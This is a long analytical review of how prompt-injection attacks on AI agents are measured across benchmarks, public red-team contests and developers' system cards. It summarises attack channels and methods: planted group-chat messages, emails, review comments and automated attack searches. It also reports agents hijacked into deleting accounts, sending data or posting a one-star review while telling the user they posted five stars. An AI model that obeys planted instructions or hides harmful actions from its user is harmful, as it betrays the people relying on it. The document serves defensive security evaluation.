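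The assistant ran on GPT-5, which was over a year old by then, and six other models or copies of models played the users. Users chose the product more often after the full attack than after neutral text, by an average of 77, 47 and 34 percentage points in three simulated environments. The attack had some effect in all 18 combinations of environment and user model. In a third of the cases, the product was worse than its rivals in quality and cost, though it always met the user's basic requirements.

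The experiment doesn't show how much of this would carry over to people, since a language model playing a customer may be easier to persuade than a real one. Because the comparison was with neutral text, the gain may also include what an ordinary sales pitch would have achieved. But the attacker needs very little, because a company that can publish a product description already has a way to reach the agent and can use the same text for every customer.

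### Real accounts

A simulated mailbox lacks a spam filter, login and message history unless its designers add them. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) therefore installed OpenClaw, an agent that works with a user's own files and accounts, on a real server. They gave it a Gmail account, accounts on three chat services, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. The accounts were real but belonged to the researchers.

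The attacker was informed but did not revise its texts after a failure. Its goals included forwarding a summary of the inbox, switching off the firewall and transferring cryptocurrency. Across 169 cases, the success rate ranged from 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other three models were GPT-5.3-Codex, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5. All five date from around the beginning of 2026 and are the newest targets in this group of experiments.

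Success rates differed greatly between entry points. Fifteen of the cases used messages in a group chat, and these succeeded every time on every model. They made up all but three of the 18 successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.6. Without them, the success rate would be 2% for Claude and 23% for Gemini.

Zhao and colleagues traced part of the cause to OpenClaw's code, which passes messages from any group member to the model under the label reserved for the user. A model that respected its labels perfectly would still obey a stranger here, because the label is wrong. That is a fault in the harness, and a better model can't be expected to repair it. (The paper also tests a defence that filters text and checks tool calls before they run.)

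Attacks by email succeeded in 2% to 20% of cases, and attacks through a document on the agent's own disk succeeded in none to half. Attacks through public code repositories succeeded in all four cases on four of the models, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that four cases are too few to establish a rate. They also ran each case only once per model, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

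### Automated searches for attacks

All these tests used attacks written in advance. A determined attacker would try something, see it fail and try again, and software can now do this with little supervision.

Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues (2026) built such a system for browser agents in *MUZZLE*. Theirs is a rehearsing attacker who practises on a copy of the agent, reads the traffic between the copy and its model, and then needs only an ordinary user account to plant the resulting attack. But the researchers scored the system on the same task and website it had practised on, and a real attacker would have to guess both.

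The targets were agents without dedicated defences, running on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-32B, models from 2024 and 2025. The paper reports 44 successful attacks, which are successful runs out of 100 rather than separate weaknesses. The agent adopted the attacker's goal in roughly 70 of the 100 runs and completed it in well over half of those. In WASP, agents that adopted the attacker's goal usually did not complete it.

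GPT-4o often recovered partway through an attack. In one test, it started to delete the user's forum account in all five runs but completed the deletion in only one, whereas GPT-4.1 started in four runs and completed all four. The agent's design also mattered. In Agent-E, one component plans and another operates the browser. The browser component reports only whether each step worked, so the planner had no way to detect that an attack had taken control of the browser component.

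Some attacks crossed from one site to another. In two of five runs, a reply on a classified-ads site led the agent to log in to a separate database with the user's stored credentials and delete a table. This required the agent to have credentials for both services and be able to use them without asking. To prevent such attacks, Syros and colleagues recommend giving agents fewer permissions and having the user confirm sensitive actions. They informed the developers of both agents but had received no reply by mid-June 2026.

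One successful search took about 15 minutes, and over a third of that was spent setting up the simulated websites. A lack of time or skill is therefore unlikely to stop such an attacker, at least against undefended agents on older models.

Newer models are harder to attack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (June 2026) ran automated searches on 80 of AgentDojo's pairings. A search that could only send text and read the replies succeeded in 45% of attempts against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, but in only 4.5% to 4.7% of attempts against GPT-5. Repeated searches raised the share of pairings broken at least once, which reached 30% across four separate searches for attacks that would work on many tasks.

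To save money, an attacker could try tuning attacks on a small open model, whose weights are available, and then using them on other models. Attacks tuned on Qwen3-4B using gradients succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models. The success rate was less than 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and up to 8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The paper concludes that attacks from small open models do not transfer to GPT-5, but its evidence covers only the gradient-tuned attacks, which are largely meaningless strings of characters fitted to one model's quirks. TRAP's attacks were readable text, and those had much in common across developers. A well-worded false message that works on one company's model may therefore also work on another's.

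Access to the weights also helped little. Random choices worked about as well as gradients, and the text-only search beat both. Using a stronger model to write the attacks helped far more. With GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini as the attacker, the success rate of the general-purpose attacks on GPT-5 rose from 0.4% to 4.7%. These attacks never worked in the travel setting, which was not used in the search, whereas CAISI's attacks on an older model had also worked in new settings.

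The attacker had nearly a full view for the 4.5% figure, knowing the exact task and seeing the agent's replies. The 4.7% figure comes from an attacker who had practised on other tasks, as a rehearsing attacker would. Knowing the exact task therefore did not bring a higher rate per attempt on GPT-5.

### Why the scores cannot form a ranking

Four of these studies tested attacks on GPT-5. The one on proactive agents measured how far users' choices shifted, and the other three reported how often the attacks succeeded.

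| Study | Attacker | What counts as success | Success rate against GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* | Rehearsing or nearly full-view, with automated search | The simulated office shows the attacker's action | 4.5% to 4.7% |
| Korgul and colleagues | Nearly blind, with fixed texts | One click | 13% |
| Wang and colleagues, on shopping | Informed, with fixed texts | A model judges that the agent carried out the attacker's goal | 42% or 53%, depending on the agent |

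The best-equipped attacker has the lowest success rate. A likely explanation is that the attackers' goals differ. Many of AgentDojo's goals have nothing to do with the user's task, and the shopping study found that such goals are much harder to achieve than a purchase in the same category. The studies also define success differently and use different software around the model.

A small design choice within one benchmark can change the result a lot. On the same mailbox task in TRAP, Claude 3.7 Sonnet clicked planted buttons 46% of the time and planted links 6% of the time. If Korgul and colleagues had tested only links, they would have reported much lower rates for the same models.

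Moving an attack to another benchmark can also change the attack. *Conartist* (2026) compared its own attack search with MUZZLE on a benchmark called ClawBench. This required replacing MUZZLE's checks for success, and the comparison allowed three attempts per case. The MUZZLE result may be a fair baseline for *Conartist*, but it isn't directly comparable to the original 44 in 100.

Comparisons within one benchmark are more reliable, because every model faces the same attacks in the same surroundings. But they show only which model does better against those attacks, and the results soon go out of date. Once a set of attacks is public, developers can train their models or filters to recognise it, and a falling score may then reflect mostly the memorising that Ye and colleagues describe. Zhao and colleagues note that the makers of Agent Red Teaming, a prominent private benchmark, have released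 only a small sample of its attacks, and that these do not transfer to frontier models. A new model could therefore resist the whole sample without being any harder to attack.

A fixed set of attacks can also be too weak from the start. Syros and colleagues compared their attacks with WASP's fixed text on three sites, and theirs succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 20% for WASP's. The 87% is inflated because they chose goals that their own system had already achieved, but if nobody had searched for stronger attacks, the published score would have been 20%.

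Simulated offices and shops remain useful longer than the attacks tested in them. AgentDojo dates from 2024, but researchers still used it to search for attacks in 2026 because they could keep its tasks and checks and replace the planted text. Software generates some new attacks, and people write others in public contests such as the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena.

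## Public contests with human attackers

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, used earlier as an example of counting, recorded 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts. The security company Gray Swan ran it for three weeks in late 2025, together with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several of the companies whose models it tested. Its 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes.

A participant chose a scenario and one of 13 models, whose names the site hid. The site then showed the developer's instructions, the user's request and the agent's work up to a tool result with a gap for the participant's text. In one scenario, a customer asks a shopping assistant to post a five-star review of a product, and the participant controls a comment among the existing reviews. The participant wins if the assistant posts a one-star review and tells the customer that it posted a five-star review.

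There were 41 such scenarios. Some involved assistants with tools such as a mail program or a smart-home controller, others coding agents, and others computer-use agents, which look at a screen and click and type. Gray Swan used four of them in a pilot round and left those four out of the main results.

### Doing harm and hiding it

The attacker in the review scenario had to achieve two things, and a separate judge checked each. The first judge was a program that compared the agent's tool calls with the harmful call the scenario specified, or checked whether the agent had run a certain command, changed certain files or clicked a certain button.

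The second judge was a language model, which scored the agent's last turn from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria. These were usually whether the agent avoided mentioning the planted instruction, or whether it gave the user a false but convincing reason for its actions. The judge didn't see the attacker's text, so that text couldn't influence it directly, and it ignored the agent's reasoning. "Hidden" therefore means hidden from someone who reads only the agent's reply. A user who checked the list of posted reviews would still notice.

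In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian (2026) argues on behalf of Gray Swan, which sells monitoring software, that attacks can do serious damage at scale because they go undetected. This holds for a bad review, which a customer who noticed it could delete, but less so for a leaked password, which has still been leaked even if the agent reports it a second later.

The contest's published rates are too low for harm of the second kind, because they count a harmful action only if it also satisfied the second judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that participants beat most often, took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those actions satisfied the second judge, which gives the published rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5, which they beat least often, has a published rate of 0.5%. Only 24% of its harmful actions satisfied the second judge, so it must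 have taken the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. Gemini was 17 times as vulnerable as Claude by the published rates, but only about eight times as vulnerable by harmful actions alone. The rates of harmful action might have been higher still if participants hadn't also had to think about concealment.

The program that checked actions also has a small flaw. *CT0* (2026), a paper about a small language model for cybersecurity, reused the attacks that Gray Swan had published. In one of the 26 scenarios the researchers counted, the program reported a harmful action even after they had replaced the attack with neutral text. This shows why such checks need a control run without an attack.

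### Differences between models and settings

Participants found a working attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 main scenarios and on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. All 13 models tested are at least a year old, so the rates are out of date, but the pattern is still informative.

Attacks succeeded 4.82% of the time against agents with tools, 3.13% against computer use agents and 2.51% against coding agents. The organisers suggest that coding agents resisted best because their scenarios came from real transcripts, which may resemble the companies' safety training material more closely. If so, the simulated scenarios exaggerate the danger somewhat. The order varies by model. Attacks on Gemini succeeded 16.2% of the time in computer use and 8.9% with tools. Claude Opus 4.5 was also weaker on computer use, at 1.1% compared with 0.6% with tools.

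The contest gave only weak evidence that more capable models are harder to fool. The organisers compared attackers' success rate against each model with the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. They found a correlation of −0.31, meaning that attacks tended to succeed less often against models with higher scores. If there were no link, a correlation at least this strong would still turn up about 30% of the time. With only 13 models, the data are compatible with a strong link and also with a weak one in the opposite direction. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on the science questions, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2.

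The link between capability and robustness looks clearer within one company's range of models. In order of increasing capability, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 had attack success rates of 1.3%, 1.0% and 0.5%. The organisers conclude that a company's training methods matter more than raw capability. This is plausible, but they didn't vary training methods in the contest.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, proposed the contest and commented on its design. This is a reason to treat the ranking with some care, but participants did not know which model they were attacking, and the more vulnerable models did not attract more attackers.

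### From one model to another

After the contest, the organisers ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model, succeeded 0% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 25% to 64% on the more vulnerable models.

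An attack that had worked on a model didn't always work on it again. For the Claude and GPT models, a repeat succeeded in half of the cases or somewhat more. An attack that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 was therefore about as likely to work on another company's model as it was to work again on Opus 4.5.

As in the TRAP benchmark, some of the asymmetry is expected, because a model that resists nearly every attack will also resist most of those that beat Qwen. But attacks that beat the strongest model also worked on the others at high rates, which would not have happened if each company's models had their own peculiar weaknesses. The models seem to share many weaknesses and to differ mainly in how strong an attack has to be. One participant's template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

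The 44 attacks come only from scenarios in which Claude Opus 4.5 failed. Those scenarios may be easy to attack on any model, which could also explain part of the effect.

Dziemian infers that an attacker who can beat the most robust model can probably beat them all. This is roughly true for someone who already has a stock of attacks that work on that model, but such attacks are hard to find. Participants needed roughly 200 attempts for each success against Claude Opus 4.5, compared with about 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

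Developers now use the 2,679 attacks as a benchmark and report scores on it for newer models. Of these attacks, 16% worked against Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the contest, and 45% worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But most of the attacks were collected from successes against models that were easy to beat. In the contest, 344 of them succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 against Claude Opus 4.5. A model that failed only against those 44 would score below 2% and look almost safe, even though they are the strongest attacks in the set.

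Outsiders can't easily check these scores because Gray Swan published only the scenarios, the judges and 95 attacks on Qwen that didn't work on any closed model. It gave the full set of attacks to the British and American institutes, and gave each company the attacks on its own models and on open models. Companies can train on the attacks they received, so Gray Swan holds the rest back for future tests. Publishing the full set would also give attackers methods they could use.

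### Whether the rates are an upper bound

The organisers call their rates an upper bound because the attackers could see the full conversation and the action they had to trigger. Other conditions also favoured the attackers. The organisers asked companies to switch off any filters they normally put in front of their models, and most models ran without the extra reasoning they can do before answering. In the later reruns, 35% of the attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 without this reasoning and 30% with it.

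But the published rates are averages over everything the participants tried, including first drafts and bad ideas, so they don't set an upper bound on how often the best attempts succeed. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, or about 320 per scenario. If every attempt had succeeded independently with a probability of 0.5%, they would have beaten the model in about 80% of the scenarios, but they beat it in 35%. So either the model's weaknesses or the participants' efforts were concentrated in a few scenarios. The second is quite possible, since the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. Few people may have seriously tried some of the scenarios in which nobody succeeded.

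The number of successes also grew at a roughly constant rate until the contest closed. This gives no sign that participants were running out of weaknesses to find, but it doesn't prove that they kept finding new ones, because they could reuse a text that worked.

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that an automated attacker trained by OpenAI, which could query its target repeatedly, later succeeded in far more of the same scenarios than the human participants.

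The claim therefore holds for one kind of attacker, someone who sends a single unrehearsed email to an unknown agent. That person will probably succeed less often than the contest's rates suggest. An attacker who rehearses until an attack works, and sends only that one, may do much better. For this second attacker, the 13 scenarios out of 37 are a more useful guide than the 0.5%, and more effort could raise the count above 13.

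### A contest in which attackers could only send email

Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest put participants in a position much closer to the plant seller's. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated mail assistant that participants could attack only by sending it an email. They tried to make the assistant send a message to an address the user hadn't chosen. They never saw the assistant's reply or the developer's instructions.

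The organisers told participants what the user would ask and which defences were in place. After each attempt, the site reported whether the assistant had retrieved the email, whether a defence had detected it, and whether the assistant had sent the right message to the right address. Participants could try as often as they liked. This makes them rehearsing attackers, though they could see less than someone who buys a copy of the product.

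The contest had four levels. In the first two, the user asked for a summary of the latest two or ten emails, and the attacker's email was always among them. In the third, the user asked about a project, so the attacker's email also had to be relevant enough for the search to find it. In the fourth, the attacker had to get the assistant to copy a confidential figure from another email.

The main phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and used two small models, Microsoft's Phi-3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The assistant retrieved 362,000 of about 371,000 submissions, and about 180,000 of those retrieved escaped detection. Of these, 7,200 led the assistant to try to send a message, and 3,000 led it to send exactly the right message, a success rate of less than 1% of all submissions.

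The defences explain most of this low rate, so the gap between it and the Arena's 3.2% does not show that attackers who see less achieve less. Another 21,400 emails produced exactly the right message but set off a detector. Without the detectors, the attackers' emails would have succeeded 6.6% of the time, even though the attackers never saw a reply. The comparison is rough, because the models were weaker than most of those in the Arena and the attackers did not have to hide anything from the user.

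Emails that escaped detection were also less likely to control the assistant, because those that passed as ordinary business were usually too mild to work. The assistant tried to send a message in 19% of the cases in which a defence had detected the email, and in 4% of the other cases.

Abdelnabi and colleagues add a second measure, the share of teams that eventually solved a level among those that attempted it. The fourth level on GPT-4o-mini gives these results:

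| Defence | Teams that succeeded |
|---|---|
| A classifier trained to recognise injected text | 60% |
| Spotlighting, which marks the emails as data | 53% |
| TaskTracker, which looks for a change of task in a model's internal activity | 44% |
| A language model asked to spot injections | 32% |
| All of these together | 17% |

Fewer than one submission in a hundred succeeded overall, but one team in six got past all the defences at once on the level meant to be hardest, because teams kept trying. Teams that beat the classifier needed 89 attempts on average, and those that beat the language-model judge needed 506. The number of attempts varied enormously, and the averages leave out teams that gave up, but an attacker can easily send a few hundred emails with a program.

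In a second phase, in March and April 2025, the organisers strengthened all the defences and blocked close variants of earlier attacks. Nobody then got past the full set of defences on GPT-4o-mini, the best result for the defenders in either contest. But the organisers made all the changes at once, so it is impossible to tell which mattered. They also dropped the third and fourth levels, and GPT-4o-mini had been hardest to attack on the first level.

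The contest's emails also worked against models they weren't written for. When the researchers replayed them later, they succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 23% on GPT-5 with extended reasoning. On earlier agent benchmarks, which use fixed templates, attacks on GPT-5 had succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. The difference may be because many of the contest's emails read like normal office correspondence. The emails also succeeded 37% of the time against a coding assistant built on GPT-4o, so they didn't depend on the mail program either.

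The researchers also had GPT-5.4 write 500 new emails based on what had worked in the contest. Of these, 18% succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and 2% against GPT-5.2, both much newer than the contest's models. GPT-5.4 wrote each email without learning whether the others had worked, so a persistent attacker could expect higher rates.

### The Arena in 2026

Gray Swan ran a larger contest in March and April 2025, before the Arena's round of late 2025. Participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times, a rate of 3.4% (Gray Swan, 2025). The later round's success rate was close, at 3.2%, but the models and scenarios had changed, so the similarity doesn't show that security stayed the same.

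In March 2026 Dziemian wrote that Gray Swan planned a new round every quarter. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the largest round so far, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, began on 20 October with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. New scenarios appeared each week until 2 November. Gray Swan doesn't seem to have published the results yet.

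The new results won't be directly comparable with those from 2025. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that every model on the public site has its safeguards switched on. Success rates should therefore be closer to what an attacker would meet in practice, but a fall since 2025 wouldn't show that the models themselves had improved, because the safeguards could account for it.

The attackers are changing as well. The best participant in Gray Swan's first contest, in 2024, was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at tricking chatbots. Attacking agents takes more technical skill, and Fredrikson says that fewer people are now both able and willing to try it. If the number of skilled participants shrinks while the models improve, a falling success rate could reflect either change. Organisers could help distinguish the two by also reporting how many experienced people worked on each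 scenario and for how long.

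## Developers' own measurements of their models

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that describes the model and the company's tests of it. For the first weeks or months, the card is often the only evidence of how well the model resists prompt injection. Developers can also run tests that outsiders can't. They can switch off the safeguards around a model to test it alone, and they can make thousands of attempts, which could get an outsider's account closed.

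### What the figures mean

To interpret a success rate, a reader needs to know the kind of agent, the number of attempts, whether safeguards were on, and whether the attacker adapted to the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, covers three kinds of agent. These are the results with extended thinking, in which the model reasons before it acts:

| Agent | Scenarios | Attempts per scenario | Successes without safeguards | Successes with safeguards |
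|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 | 200 | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 scenarios |
| Computer use | 14 | 200 | 0.54% of attempts, 1 scenario | 0.25% of attempts, 1 scenario |
| Browser | 129 | 10 | 3.70% of attempts, 11 scenarios | None |

In the coding test, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded, but the attacker succeeded at least once in a third of the scenarios. The safeguards in the first two tests were probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. The browser test used "auto mode", which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

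Anthropic presents all three as tests against adaptive attackers, but the attacker in the coding test, Gray Swan's automated tool Shade, did not adapt to Opus 5. Its attacks had been developed against earlier models on the same 40 scenarios. A low success rate could therefore mean that Opus 5 resists injection well, or that attacks developed on other models transfer poorly to it.

### Repeated attempts

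Anthropic also reports results on a benchmark that Gray Swan built from attacks in its public contests. In July the benchmark had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Against Opus 5, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. If attempts were independent and all scenarios equally hard, the second figure would be

1 − (1 − 0.002)^15 ≈ 3.0%.

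Rounding doesn't explain the gap. The 0.2% could stand for anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, but even 0.15% would give 2.2%.

Unequal scenarios do explain it, as they probably did in CAISI's test. If an attempt in scenario i succeeds with probability pᵢ, the attacker's chance of success within k attempts is the average over all scenarios of

1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k.

A scenario counts as broken after one success, so successes concentrated in a few scenarios break fewer scenarios than the same number spread evenly. Suppose that attacks on Opus 5 worked 5.6% of the time in one of the 28 scenarios and never in the others. The average success rate would be 0.2% for one attempt and (1 − 0.944^15)/28, or about 2.1%, for 15 attempts. These rates are close to the reported figures, though other patterns would fit too.

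In the computer-use test, the attacker succeeded in 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%), and all 15 successes were in one of the 14 scenarios. If they had been spread at random, about nine scenarios would have had at least one success. The average therefore doesn't describe the risk to any particular user, since the attacker's success rate is 7.5% per attempt against users whose work resembles the weak scenario and close to zero against others.

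The gap was larger for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. According to its system card, as quoted by VentureBeat, a single attempt on a graphical interface, with extended thinking and no safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. The formula gives 1 − 0.822^200, which is practically 100%. If the test had 14 scenarios, as Anthropic's later computer-use tests do, 78.6% corresponds to 11 of them. All 200 attempts would have failed in the other three, and attempts in the 11 would have succeeded about 23% of the time on average. With safeguards, the figure after 200 attempts was 57.1%, which would be eight of 14 scenarios.

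The gap between the formula's prediction and the measured success rate tends to widen with more attempts, because attackers succeed early in the easy scenarios and are left with the hard ones. The Decoder reports that Gray Swan's strong attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred.

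### Anthropic's models in 2026

The models did not improve steadily over the year. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 "somewhat less robust" than Opus 4.7 in several settings, including against prompt injection. In June, it described Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of one model, as broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 in resisting attacks on agents, although Mythos 5 had the best result on Gray Swan's benchmark up to that point.

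Opus 5 brought a large improvement in July. With extended thinking and no safeguards, the attack success rate fell from 7.03% for Opus 4.8 to 0.56% in coding, from 7.14% to 0.54% in computer use, and from 31.5% to 3.70% in the browser. Some of this improvement may only have reversed a decline in resistance with Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5, from a cheaper line of models, had even lower rates in coding (0.31%) and in the browser (0.93%). Attacks on the more powerful Mythos 5 succeeded 29.7% of the time in the browser, so greater capability evidently doesn't make a model more resistant by itself.

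Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September and included new results for Opus 5. The model had the same name in both cards, but several of its figures changed a lot:

| Test of Opus 5, with extended thinking | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's benchmark, within 15 attempts | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Coding, original attacker | 0.56% | 2.68% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Not tested | 90.93% |
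| Computer use | 0.54% | 0.18% |
| Browser, without safeguards | 3.70% | 2.09% |
| Browser, with auto mode | 0% | 0% |

The benchmark figure seems to have risen mainly because the benchmark became harder. Anthropic added nine scenarios and about 670 attacks after deciding to leave out older models that contest participants had targeted. If the original 28 scenarios still gave 2.0% and every scenario counts equally, the nine new ones would have to average about 13.5% to bring the overall figure to 4.8%.

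For security reasons, Anthropic also now requires external testers to leave on the classifiers that detect requests about hacking or biology. When a classifier flags a request, the system sends it to an older model, usually Opus 4.8. In the September coding test with the original attacker, an older model answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5 and 95% of those sent to Fable 5.1. The September figures are therefore closer to what a customer would experience, but they measure the named model less directly.

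The classifiers exist to stop users from misusing a powerful model, but they exposed innocent users to more injection by passing coding requests to an older model that was easier to hijack. Fable 5.1's rate in that test was 9.26%, but all of the failures came from the older model, and no attack worked in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Those requests may not be a fair sample, because the classifiers may have removed the most dangerous-looking attacks first. Anthropic writes that it is working on how the classifiers interact.

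The 90.93% success rate against Opus 5 comes from a new version of Shade, which Gray Swan trained for longer and on more varied attacks. It was trained on the same 40 coding scenarios that Anthropic then used to test it. Some of its successes were against the older model, but Anthropic confirms that others were against Opus 5 itself. Probes cut the rate to 18.21% of attempts, but with or without them, the attacker succeeded at least once in every scenario. Against Fable 5.1, it succeeded in 56.87% of attempts without probes, again entirely through the older model, and in 12.80% with them.

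Anthropic regards this as a stress test, because real attackers don't know the exact deployment and risk detection if they keep trying. That is a fair point about a blind attacker, but a rehearsing attacker could practise on typical coding tasks, if not on the exact scenarios. The rehearsing attacker's success rate therefore probably lies between the results for the two versions of Shade, which are very far apart.

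The September card also corrects an error. Gray Swan had discovered that earlier runs labelled "without thinking" for the newest models had used thinking, which an outsider could not have found from the published tables. In computer use, the rate for Opus 5 without thinking was 0.39% in July and 3.57% after the correction.

Later that month, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) described the new model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. Its *System Card* (2026) reports similar or better results on every injection test, but also a new weakness to malicious instructions. According to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), the weakness concerns text that users paste in themselves. Greshake and colleagues described attackers who rely on users pasting in malicious text in 2023. Probes that inspect tool results don't catch this text, because it arrives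 in the user's own message.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, the automated attacker that Wallace and colleagues describe. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the results from an August update to the GPT-5.6 system card. Indirect attacks, which reach the model through content such as emails and web pages, succeeded 3.77% of the time on Sol (the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models), 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, succeeded on Sol only about 0.05% of the time, so a company that relied on that figure would underestimate the success rate of indirect attacks by a factor of about 75.

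The indirect figures are averages over OpenAI's test environments, so they don't show whether the failures are concentrated in a few of them. One also can't extrapolate from these averages to repeated attempts, for the same reason the formula failed for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's counts of broken scenarios are more useful for this purpose.

Gray Swan's benchmark ranks the same three models in the opposite order. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Sol 20.0% of the time, Terra 30.4% and Luna 43.9%. The differences in OpenAI's test are small and may mean little, but Luna's rate on Gray Swan's benchmark is more than twice Sol's. GPT-Red's attacks may work particularly well against Sol, or the smaller models may more often fail to finish the attacker's task. A customer who chose Luna for its low rate in OpenAI's test might be choosing the most vulnerable of the three.

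In the September results, attacks on Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time, the lowest rate for any company other than Anthropic. For most of the others, the rate was between 24% and 53%, compared with 1.0% for Fable 5.1. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without safeguards specific to injection, and the others through their public services, which may have had such safeguards. Anthropic's lead looks more solid as a result, since any such safeguards would have helped its competitors.

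The companies have since released Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so these comparisons describe the models of summer 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, warns that in the company's alignment tests "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", and the same is true of injection tests.

### Whether browser injection is solved

In July, no attack in the browser test succeeded against Opus 5 with auto mode on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called this a big deal because OpenAI had conceded the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

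The suggestion has some support. The attacks failed 1,290 times in a row in environments that Anthropic had kept out of training, though they had worked almost a third of the time on Opus 4.8 without safeguards. Auto mode also makes an attacker get past two different checks, one on the incoming text and one on the outgoing action.

Finding no successful attacks in a sample does not rule out a low rate of vulnerability. Ten attempts in the same environment are not independent trials, so it is safer to count environments than attempts. If 2% of all comparable environments were vulnerable, a sample of 129 would still contain no vulnerable ones about 7% of the time. A 2% rate would be a serious problem for an agent that visits thousands of pages.

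The age of the attacks matters more. In July Anthropic called the browser test "adaptive". In the September card, it drops that word and explains that it took the attacks from testing against Opus 4.7 and applied them to newer models. The test therefore shows that attacks which worked on an older model no longer work on Opus 5 with auto mode, but not what would happen if someone developed attacks against Opus 5 and auto mode together. Anthropic warns in both cards that "fixed datasets of known attacks can provide a false sense of security".

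The coding results suggest how misleading a low attack success rate can be. The rate against Opus 5 rose from 0.56% to 90.93%, mainly because the attacker improved. Browser agents may be easier to protect than coding agents, but no one can know until a similarly strong attacker has tested them. A bug bounty that Anthropic used to report on, in which outsiders attacked its latest model directly, would be a better test. In July, Anthropic was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5.

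The zero also depends on the safeguards and the model. Without auto mode or probes, attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129 environments. Anthropic's Cowork product always runs the probes, but the table has no figures for probes alone, so a user who leaves auto mode off can't tell how much protection remains. In September, one attack got past auto mode on Fable 5, after a handover to Opus 4.8. Anthropic checked the successful browser attacks and judged them all low severity.

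Independent testing gives some further reason for caution, although it concerns a coding agent. *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code* (veganmosfet, 2026) describes ten runs in which a user asked Fable 5 to summarise a nearly empty code repository. In some runs, the agent ran untrusted code without asking. In two it looked more closely and refused, and in four the safety classifiers reacted. veganmosfet thinks Fable 5 is probably more robust than Opus 4.8, which ran the code more reliably. Ten runs by one person testing a single idea are too few to establish a failure rate, but they did reveal a failure in a product that people were using.

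Neither layer of auto mode is designed to detect lies, so a dishonest seller could still mislead a browser agent even if nobody could hijack it. On this evidence, Anthropic has made its browser agents much harder to attack with known methods, but it is premature to claim that the problem is solved.

### Where the developer's interest enters

A developer can measure fairly well whether one of its models resists a given set of attacks better than another, because it can test both under the same conditions. But the comparison tends to favour the newest model when the attacks were developed against its predecessors, as they were in the browser test and the original coding test. Opus 5 did better than Fable 5 against the original coding attacker but slightly worse against the stronger one (90.93% for Opus 5 and 86.87% for Fable 5).

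The company's interest also affects which results readers notice. The executive summary of the September card states that the model is Anthropic's most robust yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. The 56.87% appears 80 pages later. The statement is true, but it would mislead anyone who reads only the summary.

However, Anthropic published the 56.87% and the 90.93%, and it plans to use the stronger attacker as its main coding test. It also stopped reporting an older benchmark on which its models had reached nearly perfect scores. Unfavorable results like these are more credible than the zeros, because the company had a reason to hide them.

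Outsiders can check little of this because they don't have the 129 browser environments or the 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan, which runs many of the tests, works with the companies whose models it ranks. Tests by a third party with access to the scenarios and permission to write its own attacks would be more informative than another table of results from a developer.

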